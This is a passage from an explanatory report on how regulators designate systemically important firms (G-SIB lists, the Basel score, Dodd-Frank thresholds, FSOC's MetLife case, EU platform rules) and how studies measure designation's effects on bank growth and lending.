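# The effectiveness of designation-based oversight of systemically important firms, and how to measure it

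## What designation is and what it would mean for it to work

In designation-based oversight, a public authority singles out particular large firms and holds them to stricter duties than other firms in the same business. The usual reason is that such a firm's failure or misconduct could harm many people who never dealt with it. Designation is the formal step that brings a firm under the extra duties, and it may be a decision about a named firm or a rule that covers every firm above a threshold for some measure, such as assets, users or revenue. Banking has the longest record of this kind of oversight. The European Union also designates large online platforms, a council of US regulators can designate nonbank financial companies, and legislators have recently begun to write such rules for developers of the most powerful AI models.

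In all these regimes, an authority picks the firms, a law or an international standard imposes duties on them, and supervisors examine them more closely than their competitors. The duties and closer supervision are expected to reduce the danger the firms pose to everyone else.

Most regulation does not name individual firms. Basel III, the international standard for how much capital banks must hold against losses, sets minimums for banks in general. Other rules apply to an activity or a product, regardless of which firm is involved. After the crisis of 2007-08, for instance, regulators required dealers in standardised derivatives to route their trades through clearing houses. According to the *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the body through which the G20 countries coordinate financial regulation, this replaced the big banks'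 direct exposures to one another with exposures to the clearing houses. The clearing requirement applies to the trade, so a bank that stops making such trades is no longer subject to it.

The argument for a list is that neither of the other two kinds of rule fits a firm whose danger comes from its size and connections combined. A minimum strict enough for the largest bank would be far too strict for a small-town savings bank. The FSB's *Reducing the moral hazard posed by systemically important financial institutions* (2010) said that standards for large global firms should match the losses their failure would cause across the whole system. Tailoring rules this way makes the choice of firms important, because similar firms just outside the list compete without the extra costs and business can move to them. In practice authorities apply all three kinds of rule to the same banks, which makes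 it hard to separate their effects afterwards.

### From the rescues of 2008 to the list of 2011

The idea that some banks are too big to fail predates any official list of them. In 1984 the US government decided to step in rather than let any of the country's 11 largest banks collapse, as Violon, Durant and Toader recount in *The Impact of the Designation of Global Systemically Important Banks* (2020). Economists studied the bad incentives this status created, but governments took no concrete measures against them until the global financial crisis. Governments then made their implied promise of support explicit by spending large sums of public money on rescues.

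The bad incentive is called moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else is likely to bear the losses. In an invented example, a bank can make a bet with even odds of gaining €10 billion or losing €14 billion, which loses €2 billion on average. But the shareholders have only €6 billion of their own money in the bank, so in the bad case they lose €6 billion and the bank's lenders lose the other €8 billion. For the shareholders, the bet is worth €2 billion on average. Lenders who saw this coming would charge enough interest to cover their expected loss of €4 billion, which would make the bet unprofitable for the shareholders. Lenders who expect the state to repay them have no reason to charge extra, so the bank makes the bet and taxpayers cover the €8 billion if it fails.

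On 4 November 2011 the FSB published its answer, together with the first list of global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs. The list named 29 banks, 17 from Europe, eight from the United States and four from Asia. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the Basel standards, had supplied a scoring method for choosing them. The FSB's *Policy Measures to Address Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2011) attached three consequences to being listed.

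One was a capital surcharge of between 1% and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. A bank with €1 trillion of such assets and a surcharge of 1.5% has to fund itself with €15 billion more of shareholders' money. The FSB also set a 3.5% rate for a top group that it left empty, to discourage banks from growing into it. Another was closer supervision, including higher expectations for how a bank manages its risks and gathers data on them. A third was resolution planning, which means working out in advance how the authorities could wind down or restructure the bank without a public rescue or a disorderly collapse.

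Banks had to meet the planning requirements by the end of 2012, but the surcharge began to apply only in January 2016 and reached its full level in January 2019. The package has also grown, and the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) now includes a standard for total loss-absorbing capacity, which requires a bank to hold enough equity and suitable debt to cover its own losses and recapitalise itself if it fails. Violon and colleagues also mention weekly reports of a bank's main exposures and joint supervision by officials from several countries. Researchers who estimate "the effect of designation" are nearly always estimating the effect of the whole package.

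The FSB revises the list every November. It fell to 28 banks in the FSB's *2012 Update of Group of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2012), and in July 2013 the FSB (2013) extended the approach to nine insurers. Gandel reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (2026) that the membership has not changed since 2023, when Bank of Communications joined and Credit Suisse and UniCredit left. The 2026 edition again has 29 names. BNP Paribas moved up to a surcharge of 2%, and the Japanese group MUFG moved down to 1%. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank at 2.5%, and the 3.5% group is still empty. The full list in Portfolio's Hungarian news report, *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), still contains 22 of the 29 banks in the original annex. Four of the seven newcomers are Chinese. Such a stable list is convenient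 for supervisors but makes research harder, because researchers learn most from firms that enter or leave.

### Four links

A designation regime reduces a threat only if four conditions hold. The authority has to select the firms whose failure or misconduct would do the harm (selection). It has to deliver the extra oversight, with staff, powers and actual examinations (delivery). The firms have to change their conduct because of it (conduct). That change has to be large enough, and of the right kind, to lower the threat to other people (threat).

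The FSB used a similar chain when it evaluated the banking reforms in 2020. It reasoned that governments must have the powers, information and incentives to impose losses on a bank's investors instead of rescuing them. Banks must change their behaviour, investors must know enough to price the change, and all of this must be strong enough to affect the whole system. These conditions cover delivery, conduct and threat, but the evaluation took the selection of banks more or less as given.

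Good evidence for one link does not show that the next one holds, and the banking record has a counterexample at each step. The FSB selected its banks in 2011, but for more than four years none of them had to hold the international surcharge. Resolution planning has gone ahead, but the FSB found in 2020 that the average G-SIB still had over a thousand subsidiaries in more than 40 jurisdictions, a structure that would not be easy to wind down. Violon and colleagues compared 97 large banks from 2005 to 2016 and concluded that designation had slowed the growth of G-SIBs' balance sheets. They found no effect on the G-SIBs' advantage in borrowing cheaply, a sign that lenders still counted on a rescue. Conduct therefore changed in one respect, but the incentive behind the moral hazard seems to have remained.

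A real improvement inside the listed banks may not make the public safer if the risk has moved elsewhere. The FSB noted that other financial firms had picked up business from the largest banks, and that this might make the system more or less stable. A fall in the threat doesn't prove that designation worked either, because it could come from the Basel III rules for all banks or from years of low interest rates.

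The threat is also the hardest link to observe, because large banks seldom fail. The FSB counted only three resolutions of systemically important banks in the years before its 2020 report. In the preface to its 2021 follow-up report, the FSB concluded that the reforms had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk, but acknowledged that the evidence was indirect because so few banks had gone through resolution.

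Martin Hellwig, an economist who commented on the 2020 draft, would object to the picture of a chain. His *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (2020) argues that the FSB paid too little attention to how parts of the financial system depend on one another, which linear causes and effects capture poorly. He has a point, especially about the threat, because the damage from one bank's failure depends on the state of the others at the time, and banks that each look safer can still fail together if they hold the same assets. The chain is still useful for identifying which link a study bears on.

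People also disagree about how far the threat must fall before the regime counts as a success. The FSB asked whether the reforms were reducing the risks. In its *Response to the FSB consultation* (2020), Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, took the aim to be removing the public's implicit guarantee "once and for all". If a funding advantage shrank but didn't disappear, the reforms would meet the FSB's standard but not Finance Watch's.

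### Two opposing predictions

Even if selection and delivery both go well, theory does not settle whether a designated bank will take less risk or more. Hans Degryse, Mike Mariathasan and T. H. Tang explain why in a column for VoxEU, an economics policy site. The extra capital and supervision are meant to restrain risk-taking, but designation also confirms that the authorities regard the bank as too big to fail, which may make lenders more confident of a rescue. They add that designation is costly, and that a bank might take on more risk to recover the cost.

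The bet from earlier shows how both predictions can be right about their own mechanism. Suppose that before designation, lenders put the odds of a rescue at one in two. They then charge €2 billion, half of their expected loss, and the bet is worth nothing to the shareholders. Designation makes lenders certain of a rescue, so they stop charging for the risk. If the surcharge raises the shareholders' stake from €6 billion to €8 billion, the bet is worth €1 billion to them on average, and designation has made the bank more reckless. If the surcharge raises their stake to €11 billion, they lose half a billion on average from the bet, so they don't take it. The effect of designation depends on the size of the surcharge relative to the shift in what lenders believe.

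Resolution planning is meant to convince lenders that the authorities can and will make them absorb losses. If it succeeds, being on the list could even raise a bank's borrowing costs. The certification effect also depends on lenders learning something new from the list. The *Financial Times* had printed a leaked and partly wrong version two years before the official one, and few lenders can have learned from the official list that JPMorgan was large. If certification does harm, the harm should be greatest for banks whose status was in doubt. Designated banks' borrowing costs are therefore a natural place to look for it.

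### How to tell what designation did

The effect of designation is the difference between what the designated firms did and what the same firms would have done without it. Nobody can observe what they would have done, which is called the counterfactual. Suppose risky loans fall from 20% of lending to 14% in the three years after a group of banks is designated. If a weak economy would have lowered the share to 16% anyway, designation accounts for only two of the six percentage points.

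A randomised trial would supply a counterfactual directly. The FSB's *Framework for Post-Implementation Evaluation* (2017) calls such trials the gold standard but notes that most financial reforms do not lend themselves to randomisation. No regulator is going to choose systemically important banks at random, so researchers have to build the counterfactual from other firms.

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in designated firms with the change in similar undesignated ones. In the same example, the share of risky loans fell from 20% to 14% at the designated banks and from 15% to 11% at a group of large undesignated banks. The share fell by six percentage points in the first group and four in the second, so the estimated effect of designation is a reduction of two points. Comparing only the final year, 14% against 11%, might suggest that designation had made banks riskier.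 Subtracting one change from the other removes any fixed difference between the groups.

Comparing listed banks with unlisted ones does not remove differences that develop between them during the study period, which makes G-SIBs a difficult case. Violon and colleagues point out that Basel III may have affected G-SIBs differently because of their business, and that there is no clear date on which treatment began because their duties were phased in. The policy can also change the comparison group. Suppose the share falls by six points at the listed banks and by four at the unlisted ones, but risky borrowers turned away by the listed banks added one point to the unlisted banks' share. Without those borrowers, the unlisted banks' share would have fallen by five points, so the true effect on the listed banks is one point, but the study would report two.

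Regression discontinuity instead compares firms just below the designation threshold with firms just above it. Suppose a rule designates every bank with more than €200 billion in assets, and risky loans make up 13% of lending at banks just below the line and 12% at banks just above it. A bank with €199 billion should be much like a bank with €201 billion in other respects, so the drop of one percentage point is an estimate of designation's effect. In a full analysis, the researcher traces how risk varies with size on each side of the threshold and measures the gap between the two curves at that point.

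This estimate applies to banks near the threshold and is little guide to the effect on a bank ten times as large, which may be the one everyone worries about. The G-SIB list is also so short that there are few banks near the threshold to compare. The method also assumes that firms don't choose which side of the threshold they are on. If banks with €205 billion in assets sell some until they have €198 billion, the group just below the threshold will include more of the banks that had the most to gain from avoiding designation, and the jump at the threshold will partly reflect that sorting as well as the effect of designation.

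## How regimes choose the firms they designate

An authority that picks firms for extra oversight can miss a dangerous firm or impose costs on a harmless one without protecting anyone. A higher threshold for designation spares more harmless firms but misses more dangerous ones.

Both mistakes also distort later measurements of success. If most firms on a list were harmless to begin with, even excellent supervision will show little effect. If the list misses the dangerous firms, the listed ones may become safer while the public stays exposed to the unlisted ones.

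Authorities choose firms by calculating a score, setting a fixed threshold, judging each case, or presuming that a large firm qualifies and letting it argue otherwise. Most regimes mix these methods.

### The Basel score

The Basel Committee scores banks by their share of the world's large-bank business. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, the chapter of its rules that sets out the method in the version effective from 2021, starts from the 75 largest banks by total exposures, which means roughly everything a bank has lent, invested or promised to lend. The sample also takes in the previous year's G-SIBs and any bank that a national supervisor adds. Each bank reports 13 indicators, and its score on an indicator is its share of the sample's total:

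*indicator score = (the bank's amount ÷ the total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000*

A bank with 2.5% of all exposures scores 250 on that indicator. By the totals in the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a page of current data and thresholds, this took about €2.8 trillion of exposures at the end of 2024. The indicators fall into five categories that count equally, and the overall score is the average of the five. Here is an invented bank:

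| Category (20% each) | Indicators | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 250 |
| Cross-jurisdictional activity | Claims and debts outside the home country | 200 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to other financial firms, borrowing from them, securities issued | 100 |
| Substitutability | Client assets in safekeeping, payments, underwriting, trading volume | 180 |
| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, securities held for trading or sale, "Level 3" assets (those a bank must value with its own models) | 220 |
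| **Average** | | **190** |

The Committee lists banks that score 130 or more and sorts them into buckets 100 points wide. This bank is in the first bucket, from 130 to 229, which carries a surcharge of 1.0%. The rate rises with each bucket, up to the empty one that starts at 530. The bank's five scores add up to 950. A drop of just over 300 points in that sum would take the bank off the list, and an increase of nearly 200 would raise its surcharge to 1.5%.

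Every score is a share, so the amount a bank needs to reach a given score rises as the industry grows. A bank needed about €860 billion of exposures to score 130 on size at the end of 2013, and about €1.46 trillion at the end of 2024. This keeps general growth from putting ordinary banks on the list. But if all the large banks doubled in size together, no score would change, although each failure might do far more damage.

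The equal weights make a bank's score much more sensitive to some assets than to others. At the end of 2024, the whole sample held €756 billion of Level 3 (hard-to-value) assets, against €112 trillion of total exposures. Another billion euros of Level 3 assets therefore adds about 0.9 points to a bank's overall score, while another billion of ordinary exposures adds about 0.02. Selling a euro of hard-to-value assets lowers the score about fifty times as much as cutting lending by a euro, whether or not those assets are what makes the bank dangerous.

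The Committee has already corrected one such effect. In 2013 it found that the substitutability category was raising the scores of banks that dominate payments, underwriting or safekeeping by more than intended, so it capped the category score at 500. The cap lowers the average score of a bank that would have scored 1,000 in the category by 100 points, which is the width of a bucket. It therefore helps only the banks whose services would be hardest to replace. The Committee planned to look for a way to remove the cap, but it was still part of the method in late 2025.

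Supervisors can override the score in exceptional cases, and can add a bank that scores below 130. A home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its own bank's surcharge than to raise it, while a foreign supervisor needs a stronger case to raise it. The Committee says this is because it sets minimum standards, but the rule is also a sensible guard against governments that protect their national champions. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identification as a global systemically important BHC* makes any bank holding company (a company that owns a bank) a G-SIB if its score reaches 130. The Federal Reserve then sets the size of its surcharge, as Gandel notes.

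Surcharge increases take effect slowly. BNP Paribas moved up the 2026 list based on figures for the end of 2025, but according to Portfolio it must meet the higher surcharge only from January 2028. A bank that grows quickly can therefore run for two years under a requirement that fits its old size. By contrast, MUFG's lower surcharge can apply at once, unless the national authority delays it.

### A fixed line for US banks

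The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform law after the financial crisis, used a single size threshold for bank holding companies. It placed every one with at least $50 billion in total assets under stricter Federal Reserve standards for capital, liquid reserves, risk management and resolution planning.

Anyone with a bank's accounts can tell whether a size threshold covers it, and no official has to defend the choice in court. But a size threshold does not account for what the bank does. A $50 billion threshold, for example, would burden a $60 billion savings bank that lends to homeowners and funds itself with insured deposits. It would miss a $45 billion bank that settles trades for half the brokers in the country, even though the smaller bank's failure would stop the market.

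Congress also did not index the threshold to inflation, so it became stricter in real terms each year. In 2018, the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised it to $250 billion. Banks with less than $100 billion in assets left the regime immediately, and the Federal Reserve gained discretion over those between $100 billion and $250 billion, so a purely mechanical test became partly a matter of judgement. Congress had become more concerned about designating too many banks than too few, although the released banks were no less risky than before.

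### Case by case: FSOC and MetLife

For insurers, finance companies and other nonbanks, the same Act bases designation on judgement. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a panel of US regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if it concludes that either material financial distress at the company or the nature and scale of its business could threaten US financial stability. FSOC (2023) shortens these two grounds to "material financial distress or activities".

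As the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) explains, the US Financial Stability Oversight Council begins with a preliminary evaluation based on public and regulatory information, then votes on whether to open a detailed one. It designated four companies in 2013 and 2014: AIG, General Electric's finance arm, Prudential and MetLife. It later lifted the first three designations, and a federal court struck down MetLife's.

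The outcome of the MetLife case depended on how to read "material financial distress". FSOC designated the insurer in December 2014, arguing that its distress might cause losses at firms that had lent to it or relied on it, and that a forced sale of its assets might disrupt markets. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which argued against the designation in court, objected that FSOC had assumed the distress without asking how plausible it was. FSOC agreed that it had not estimated the probability of distress, but argued in its brief that this was reasonable and that it had no duty to weigh the costs of designation against the benefits.

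Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled for MetLife on 30 March 2016. She held that FSOC should have analysed the insurer's vulnerability to distress and had broken its own guidelines, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Calls FSOC Review of MetLife ‘Fatally Flawed;’ Government Vows Appeal* (2016). In her opinion, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2016), she accepts that an agency may change its reading of a statute if it explains why. FSOC had defined the key terms in formal guidance years earlier, and she found that it then ignored or abandoned two of the definitions. Much of the ruling is therefore about consistency, so it is weaker authority than people sometimes assume for the idea that every regulator must estimate the likelihood of failure.

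On appeal, the Constitutional Accountability Center (2017), a legal advocacy group, argued that the ruling would undermine Congress's plan. It said the Council had been right to ask whether distress at MetLife could threaten the country. The government dropped its appeal after a change of administration, so no higher court settled the matter.

The Council's guidance has since changed with the party in the White House. In 2019 the Council committed to addressing risky activities across a market before turning to individual firms, designating a company only if the expected benefits justified the costs, and assessing how likely that company was to get into distress. The 2023 guidance removed all three commitments. On 25 March 2026 the Council voted unanimously to propose restoring them.

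FSOC's *Authority To Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) also contains elements that the 2019 version lacked. The Council would tell a company under review what it or its regulators could do to remove the threat, and would expect them to do it within 180 days. It would count harm to economic growth among the costs of designation. It would define a threat more narrowly than in 2023, requiring that the damage to the wider economy be severe. It would also delete "destabilizing activities", which had covered activities involving moral hazard, from its list of vulnerabilities. The Council called this heading poorly defined and the reasoning behind it circular.

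The proposal doesn't appear to be final. The Council's members were still working towards a final text at their 15 July meeting, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). On 29 September they voted on a budget and the July minutes, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring* (2026). No report of a final version had appeared by late November, so the 2023 guidance formally remains in place, although the Council has voted to replace it. If the Council adopts the text, future Councils will find the analytical methods harder to change, because the methods would move from a stand-alone document into an appendix that the Council has bound itself not to amend without public comment.

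A fair argument for looking at activities first is that a rule for an activity also binds a firm's undesignated competitors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the proposal would again tackle practices across markets "rather than single out individual firms", according to ABA Banking Journal's *FSOC proposes new guidelines for determining nonbank risks to financial stability* (2026). But the Council can only recommend such rules to the agency in charge, which may refuse. Where no agency is in charge, the Council can only report to Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026) concludes that the proposal would make Federal Reserve supervision of nonbanks "all but impossible".

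The cost-benefit test may be the larger obstacle. Suppose a company's collapse would cost the economy $2 trillion. If designation cut the yearly chance of collapse from 0.20% to 0.15%, the benefit would be $1 billion a year. If it cut the chance only to 0.19%, the benefit would be $200 million a year. The company's accountants can document a compliance cost of $300 million quite precisely, but nobody can tell from data which of the two probability estimates is right. The result therefore depends on an assumption that can't be checked, and the side that must prove its case will usually lose. The proposal does let the Council weigh benefits qualitatively, and it would count the loss of an implicit too-big-to-fail subsidy as a benefit, so the outcome would depend a good deal on who applies the test.

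### Presumption and rebuttal: online platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, places the burden of proof on the firm. It covers "gatekeepers", companies whose app stores, search engines, social networks or similar services other businesses need in order to reach customers. A company qualifies by presumption if it meets tests of both money and users:

- It has had an annual turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and it offers the same service in at least three member states.
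- The service has had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years.

The company must notify the European Commission within two months of crossing these thresholds, and the Commission then has 45 working days to designate it. The company may argue that it is an exception. The Commission can reject arguments that don't clearly put the presumption in doubt, or it can open a longer investigation. It can also designate a company that doesn't meet the thresholds after an investigation.

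The Commission has used its discretion to depart from the thresholds. When it named the first six gatekeepers in September 2023, it accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser should stay outside the regime even though they met the thresholds. In April 2024 it added iPadOS, the operating system of Apple's tablets, which did not meet the thresholds.

The EU's Digital Services Act, also from 2022, comes closer to using a fixed threshold. An online platform or search engine with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society, whatever its turnover. A company can dispute the user count, but the Act does not let it avoid designation by arguing that a service of that size is harmless. Platforms publish their own user figures, so designation depends heavily on the definition of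 an active user.

The United Kingdom kept the burden of proof on the regulator. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the Competition and Markets Authority can give a company "strategic market status" for a particular digital activity. The company's turnover must exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The authority must also show that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance, looking at least five years ahead. It has nine months to investigate, which it can extend in some circumstances. A British case therefore takes longer than a straightforward EU designation, but the process should catch fewer companies that are merely large.

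### Suppliers that banks cannot easily replace

Financial firms increasingly rely on computing bought from a few non-bank suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets the three EU supervisory agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets designate such suppliers as critical. The agencies consider how a large operational failure at the supplier would affect financial services, how important its financial customers are to the system, whether those customers use it for critical functions, and how hard it would be for them to switch. A supplier has six weeks to respond before the agencies decide, and one they have not designated can apply for designation.

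Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the UK Treasury may designate a supplier as a critical third party if it believes that a disruption to the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consult the financial regulators and consider how essential the services are, and how many and what kinds of firms depend on them. The UK and EU criteria both resemble the substitutability category in the Basel score, but they are applied by judgement rather than calculation.

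### Possible harm, likely harm, or neither

The Basel Committee says it measures the impact of a bank's failure, not its likelihood. The asset threshold in Dodd-Frank and the tests for technology suppliers also measure impact, but more crudely. FSOC considered impact alone in the MetLife case and in 2023. It considered both impact and likelihood in 2019, and its current proposal does so again.

Ranking firms by possible harm alone can produce a different list from ranking them by harm multiplied by likelihood. Suppose one firm has a one in 1,000 chance of failing each year, at a cost of €500 billion, while another has a one in 50 chance, at a cost of €50 billion. A regulator that considers only possible harm would designate the first firm. Multiplying harm by likelihood gives €0.5 billion a year for the first firm and €1 billion for the second, so a regulator with one place on its list should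 designate the second.

There are still good reasons to leave the likelihood of failure out of the choice. It can change within weeks, too fast for a yearly list to follow. Designation is also supposed to reduce it, so a regulator that released every firm once it looked safe would remove the oversight that may have made it safe. And the duties that come with designation can address likelihood after a firm is chosen. If a large bank's failure would do ten times the harm of a smaller bank's, requiring enough extra capital to make its failure a tenth as likely as the smaller bank's would make the expected harm from the two equal.

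MetLife's side had a point in objecting to assumed distress. If a regulator assumes that a very large company fails, the consequences will nearly always look grave, so the test doesn't separate dangerous firms from harmless ones. An asset manager that passes investment losses on to its clients, for example, can hardly go bankrupt the way a bank can. The 2026 proposal would have the Council consider features that do separate dangerous firms from harmless ones, such as heavy borrowing and reliance on short-term lenders. These features are also visible in a firm's accounts, so a regulator could use them without pretending to know the exact probability of distress. This seems a better approach than either assuming distress or requiring a forecast of it.

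Platform rules fit this scheme less well, because the feared harm is mostly misconduct by a healthy company. The number of users measures possible harm, since it shows how many people a harmful service could reach. Turnover and market value measure a company's wealth, which the Digital Markets Act treats, together with user numbers, as a sign of market power. Neither measures the harm or its likelihood. The British test examines market power directly, but having the power to do harm does not make a company likely to do it.

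### What each method gives up

| Method | Can a firm predict its status? | Time to designation or new duties | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel score | Largely, though it depends on other banks' figures | About two years from the reporting date to a higher surcharge | A score below 130 in a later year, unless supervisors object |
| Dodd-Frank asset line | Yes | No separate decision needed | Shrinking, or a change in the law |
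| FSOC's judgement | Hardly, since the guidance keeps changing | A two-stage review, plus up to 180 days under the proposal | A Council vote after a yearly review, or a court ruling |
| Digital Markets Act | Mostly, apart from rebuttals and cases below the thresholds | 45 working days from notification, then six months to comply | A review at least every three years |
| Digital Services Act | Yes, if the firm accepts how users are counted | Four months from notification of the decision to the duties | A full year below 45 million users |
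| UK strategic market status | Only that a smaller firm is safe | A nine-month inquiry | The end of a five-year term, or earlier release |

Predictable tests are also the easiest to game, because a firm that knows the threshold can work out exactly how much to shed. A formula with 13 indicators gives the firm more figures to reduce than a single threshold does, although each affects the total less. The Digital Markets Act forbids companies to split up their services to stay below its thresholds. Judgement is harder to game with accounting, but it invites lobbying and lawsuits. FSOC's record suggests that these can work just as well, as the Council hasn't designated a nonbank company since 2014.

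Among firms close to it, a fixed threshold captures some harmless firms and misses some dangerous ones, and raising it reduces the first error but increases the second. The Basel method is better at distinguishing between large banks, but its score won't reflect a danger that none of its indicators captures unless a supervisor intervenes. FSOC has lately been so reluctant to designate harmless firms that its main risk is missing a dangerous one. The EU presumes that firms above its threshold should be designated, but allows discretion on both sides of it. This looks like the most robust design on paper, since the Commission can correct either error without new legislation, but it depends on an authority that has the staff to examine rebuttals and is willing to designate a company below the threshold.

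The method of selection also limits what researchers can find out afterwards. The Basel Committee publishes the indicators of banks on both sides of the 130-point cutoff, which are the data needed for a regression discontinuity. Researchers can use the same method with a size threshold, and they have more firms to compare. Case-by-case judgement gives them very little to study, because only four nonbank companies were designated, each for its own reasons, and there is no record of how close any other company came.

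## Comparisons of designated and undesignated banks

Five research teams have compared G-SIBs with other large banks before and after the FSB began publishing its list. A sixth compared banks just above and just below the thresholds that euro-area countries use to designate banks of national importance. Most found that designated banks grew more slowly or lent to safer borrowers. The teams disagree about whether total lending fell, and their evidence on whether the banks' creditors still expect a rescue is weak.

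### Growth and capital

Violon and colleagues drew their 97 banks from 22 countries, and each had more than €200 billion in assets. They counted a bank as a G-SIB if the FSB had listed it at least once between 2011 and 2016, and used the rest as the control group. The G-SIBs' assets grew by an average of 10.3% a year in 2005-11 and by 0.5% a year in 2012-16. At the other banks, growth slowed from 12.6% to 8.5%. Growth slowed by 5.7 percentage points more at the G-SIBs, or 5.8 points after adjusting for economic conditions in each bank's country. For a bank with €1 trillion of assets, 5.8 points is about €58 billion less growth in a year.

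Slower growth also left the G-SIBs less dependent on debt. Their ratio of Tier 1 capital (mainly shareholders' money) to total assets rose by 0.6 percentage points more than at other banks, although their capital grew no faster. Designation had no detectable effect on the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets, even though the surcharge applies to that ratio. One reason is that other banks were raising this ratio too, in some cases perhaps because their own governments had designated them. Another is that the G-SIBs' average risk weight rose by 4.6 percentage points relative to other banks. They may have been taking more risk, but new Basel rules had also raised the weights on trading assets, which G-SIBs hold more of. The G-SIBs' share of bad loans fell slightly.

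The finding that G-SIBs kept their funding advantage is uncertain. Violon and colleagues estimated that G-SIBs paid about 0.42 points less interest on deposits than comparable banks, and that designation narrowed this gap by 0.09 points. The standard error is large, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a widening of 0.18 points to a narrowing of 0.36 points, which would remove most of the advantage. Deposit rates are also a poor measure of the advantage, because many deposits are insured at any bank, designated or not.

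An average effect can also mask differences among designated banks. In *Does regulation only bite the less profitable?*, Goel, Lewrick and Mathur (2021) used the Basel score as their outcome, adjusting it so that a bank's score would not rise just because its competitors had shrunk. They split the banks into two halves by return on assets before the reform and compared G-SIBs with undesignated banks in each half. Among the less profitable banks, G-SIBs reduced their scores relative to undesignated banks. Among the more profitable banks, G-SIBs continued to grow at a similar pace to undesignated banks.

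In the Bank of England's 2024 version of the paper, which covers more than 80 banks from 21 countries, the three economists estimate that higher profitability added about 41 points to the average score of the more profitable G-SIBs, almost half the width of a surcharge bucket. By the end of the period, it had added 4.6 percentage points to these banks' global market share.

More profitable banks are less likely to shrink in response to a surcharge, mostly because they can build capital faster from retained profit. Suppose a surcharge requires two banks to add €5 billion of capital each. A bank that can retain €2.5 billion of profit a year will meet the requirement in two years. A bank that can retain €0.5 billion a year needs ten, so it will probably sell assets or lend less instead. The profitable bank also gives up more income if it shrinks. The extra capital it must hold lets it absorb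 larger losses than before, but the surcharge has not discouraged it from growing.

### Lending to companies

A designated bank may lend less because its customers want less credit. To rule this out, Degryse, Mariathasan and Tang (2020), in *GSIB status and corporate lending*, compared what designated and undesignated banks lent to the same company. They used syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower, and followed 81 banking groups for a year before and a year after the first official G-SIB list. Overall, the designated banks cut this lending by 9.1% relative to the other banks. For loans to the same company, the relative cut was 6%, which suggests that some of the larger figure came from differences between the banks' customers.

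The cuts fell on risky borrowers, whose supply of loans from G-SIBs shrank by 8%. Risky companies that depended on G-SIBs then had 2.2% lower asset growth and 5.4% lower investment growth than similarly risky companies that did not.

The *Financial Times* leak of 2009 makes it possible to test whether official confirmation encourages risk-taking, because the confirmation was news mainly about the banks the newspaper had left out. Those banks cut their lending by 10% to 11%, while the banks it had correctly named cut theirs by 3% to 5%. The omitted banks also became more likely to stop lending to risky borrowers and less likely to start. In the first year at least, any encouragement the new status gave to risk-taking was weaker than its restraining effect.

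Degryse and colleagues attribute the restraint in lending more to closer supervision than to capital. Banks that could expect a lower surcharge cut their lending to a given company by 6.5%, while those that could expect a higher one showed no significant change. If capital were the reason, the banks expecting a higher surcharge should have cut more. But supervisors presumably watch the banks with the highest scores at least as closely as the others, so supervision doesn't explain the lack of a significant change at those banks either. That group was also small, so the study could easily have missed an effect there. Degryse and colleagues reach their conclusion by elimination, without measuring what supervisors did, so it is at best suggestive evidence about whether supervisors delivered closer oversight.

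Behn and Schramm (2020), in *The impact of G-SIB identification on bank lending*, also studied syndicated loans. They found no effect on the total supply of credit, but the affected banks' loans and borrowers became substantially less risky. Their data run from 2010 to 2018, and the longer period may account for the difference. A bank that cuts lending in the first year can make up the volume later while still avoiding risky borrowers. Degryse and colleagues instead suggest that a longer period also captures the effects of other events.

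Behn and Schramm also found that the gap between the interest rates charged by G-SIBs and by other banks had narrowed, which they take as indirect evidence that the G-SIBs had lost part of their funding subsidy. This result is more hopeful than the one on deposits, but it could have another cause. A bank that must fund its loans with more shareholders' money may charge borrowers more, even if its own lenders are as sure of a rescue as before.

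Favara, Ivanov and Rezende studied the United States alone. According to the summary by Degryse and colleagues, they used data on corporate loans of at least $1 million and the surcharges that followed from the list of November 2014. US G-SIBs cut their lending to companies relative to other US banks, most of all to riskier borrowers. Banks less affected by the surcharges then made up the difference. An advantage of comparing banks within one country is that both groups face largely the same national rules and economy.

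### Just above and just below a national threshold

EU countries also designate "other systemically important institutions", which are banks whose failure would damage the national economy. Each national authority scores its banks on size, importance to the economy, complexity and interconnectedness. It designates those that reach a threshold, normally 350 points, though a country may set it anywhere from 275 to 425. More than 110 euro-area banks have been designated, so there are enough banks near the thresholds for a regression discontinuity design.

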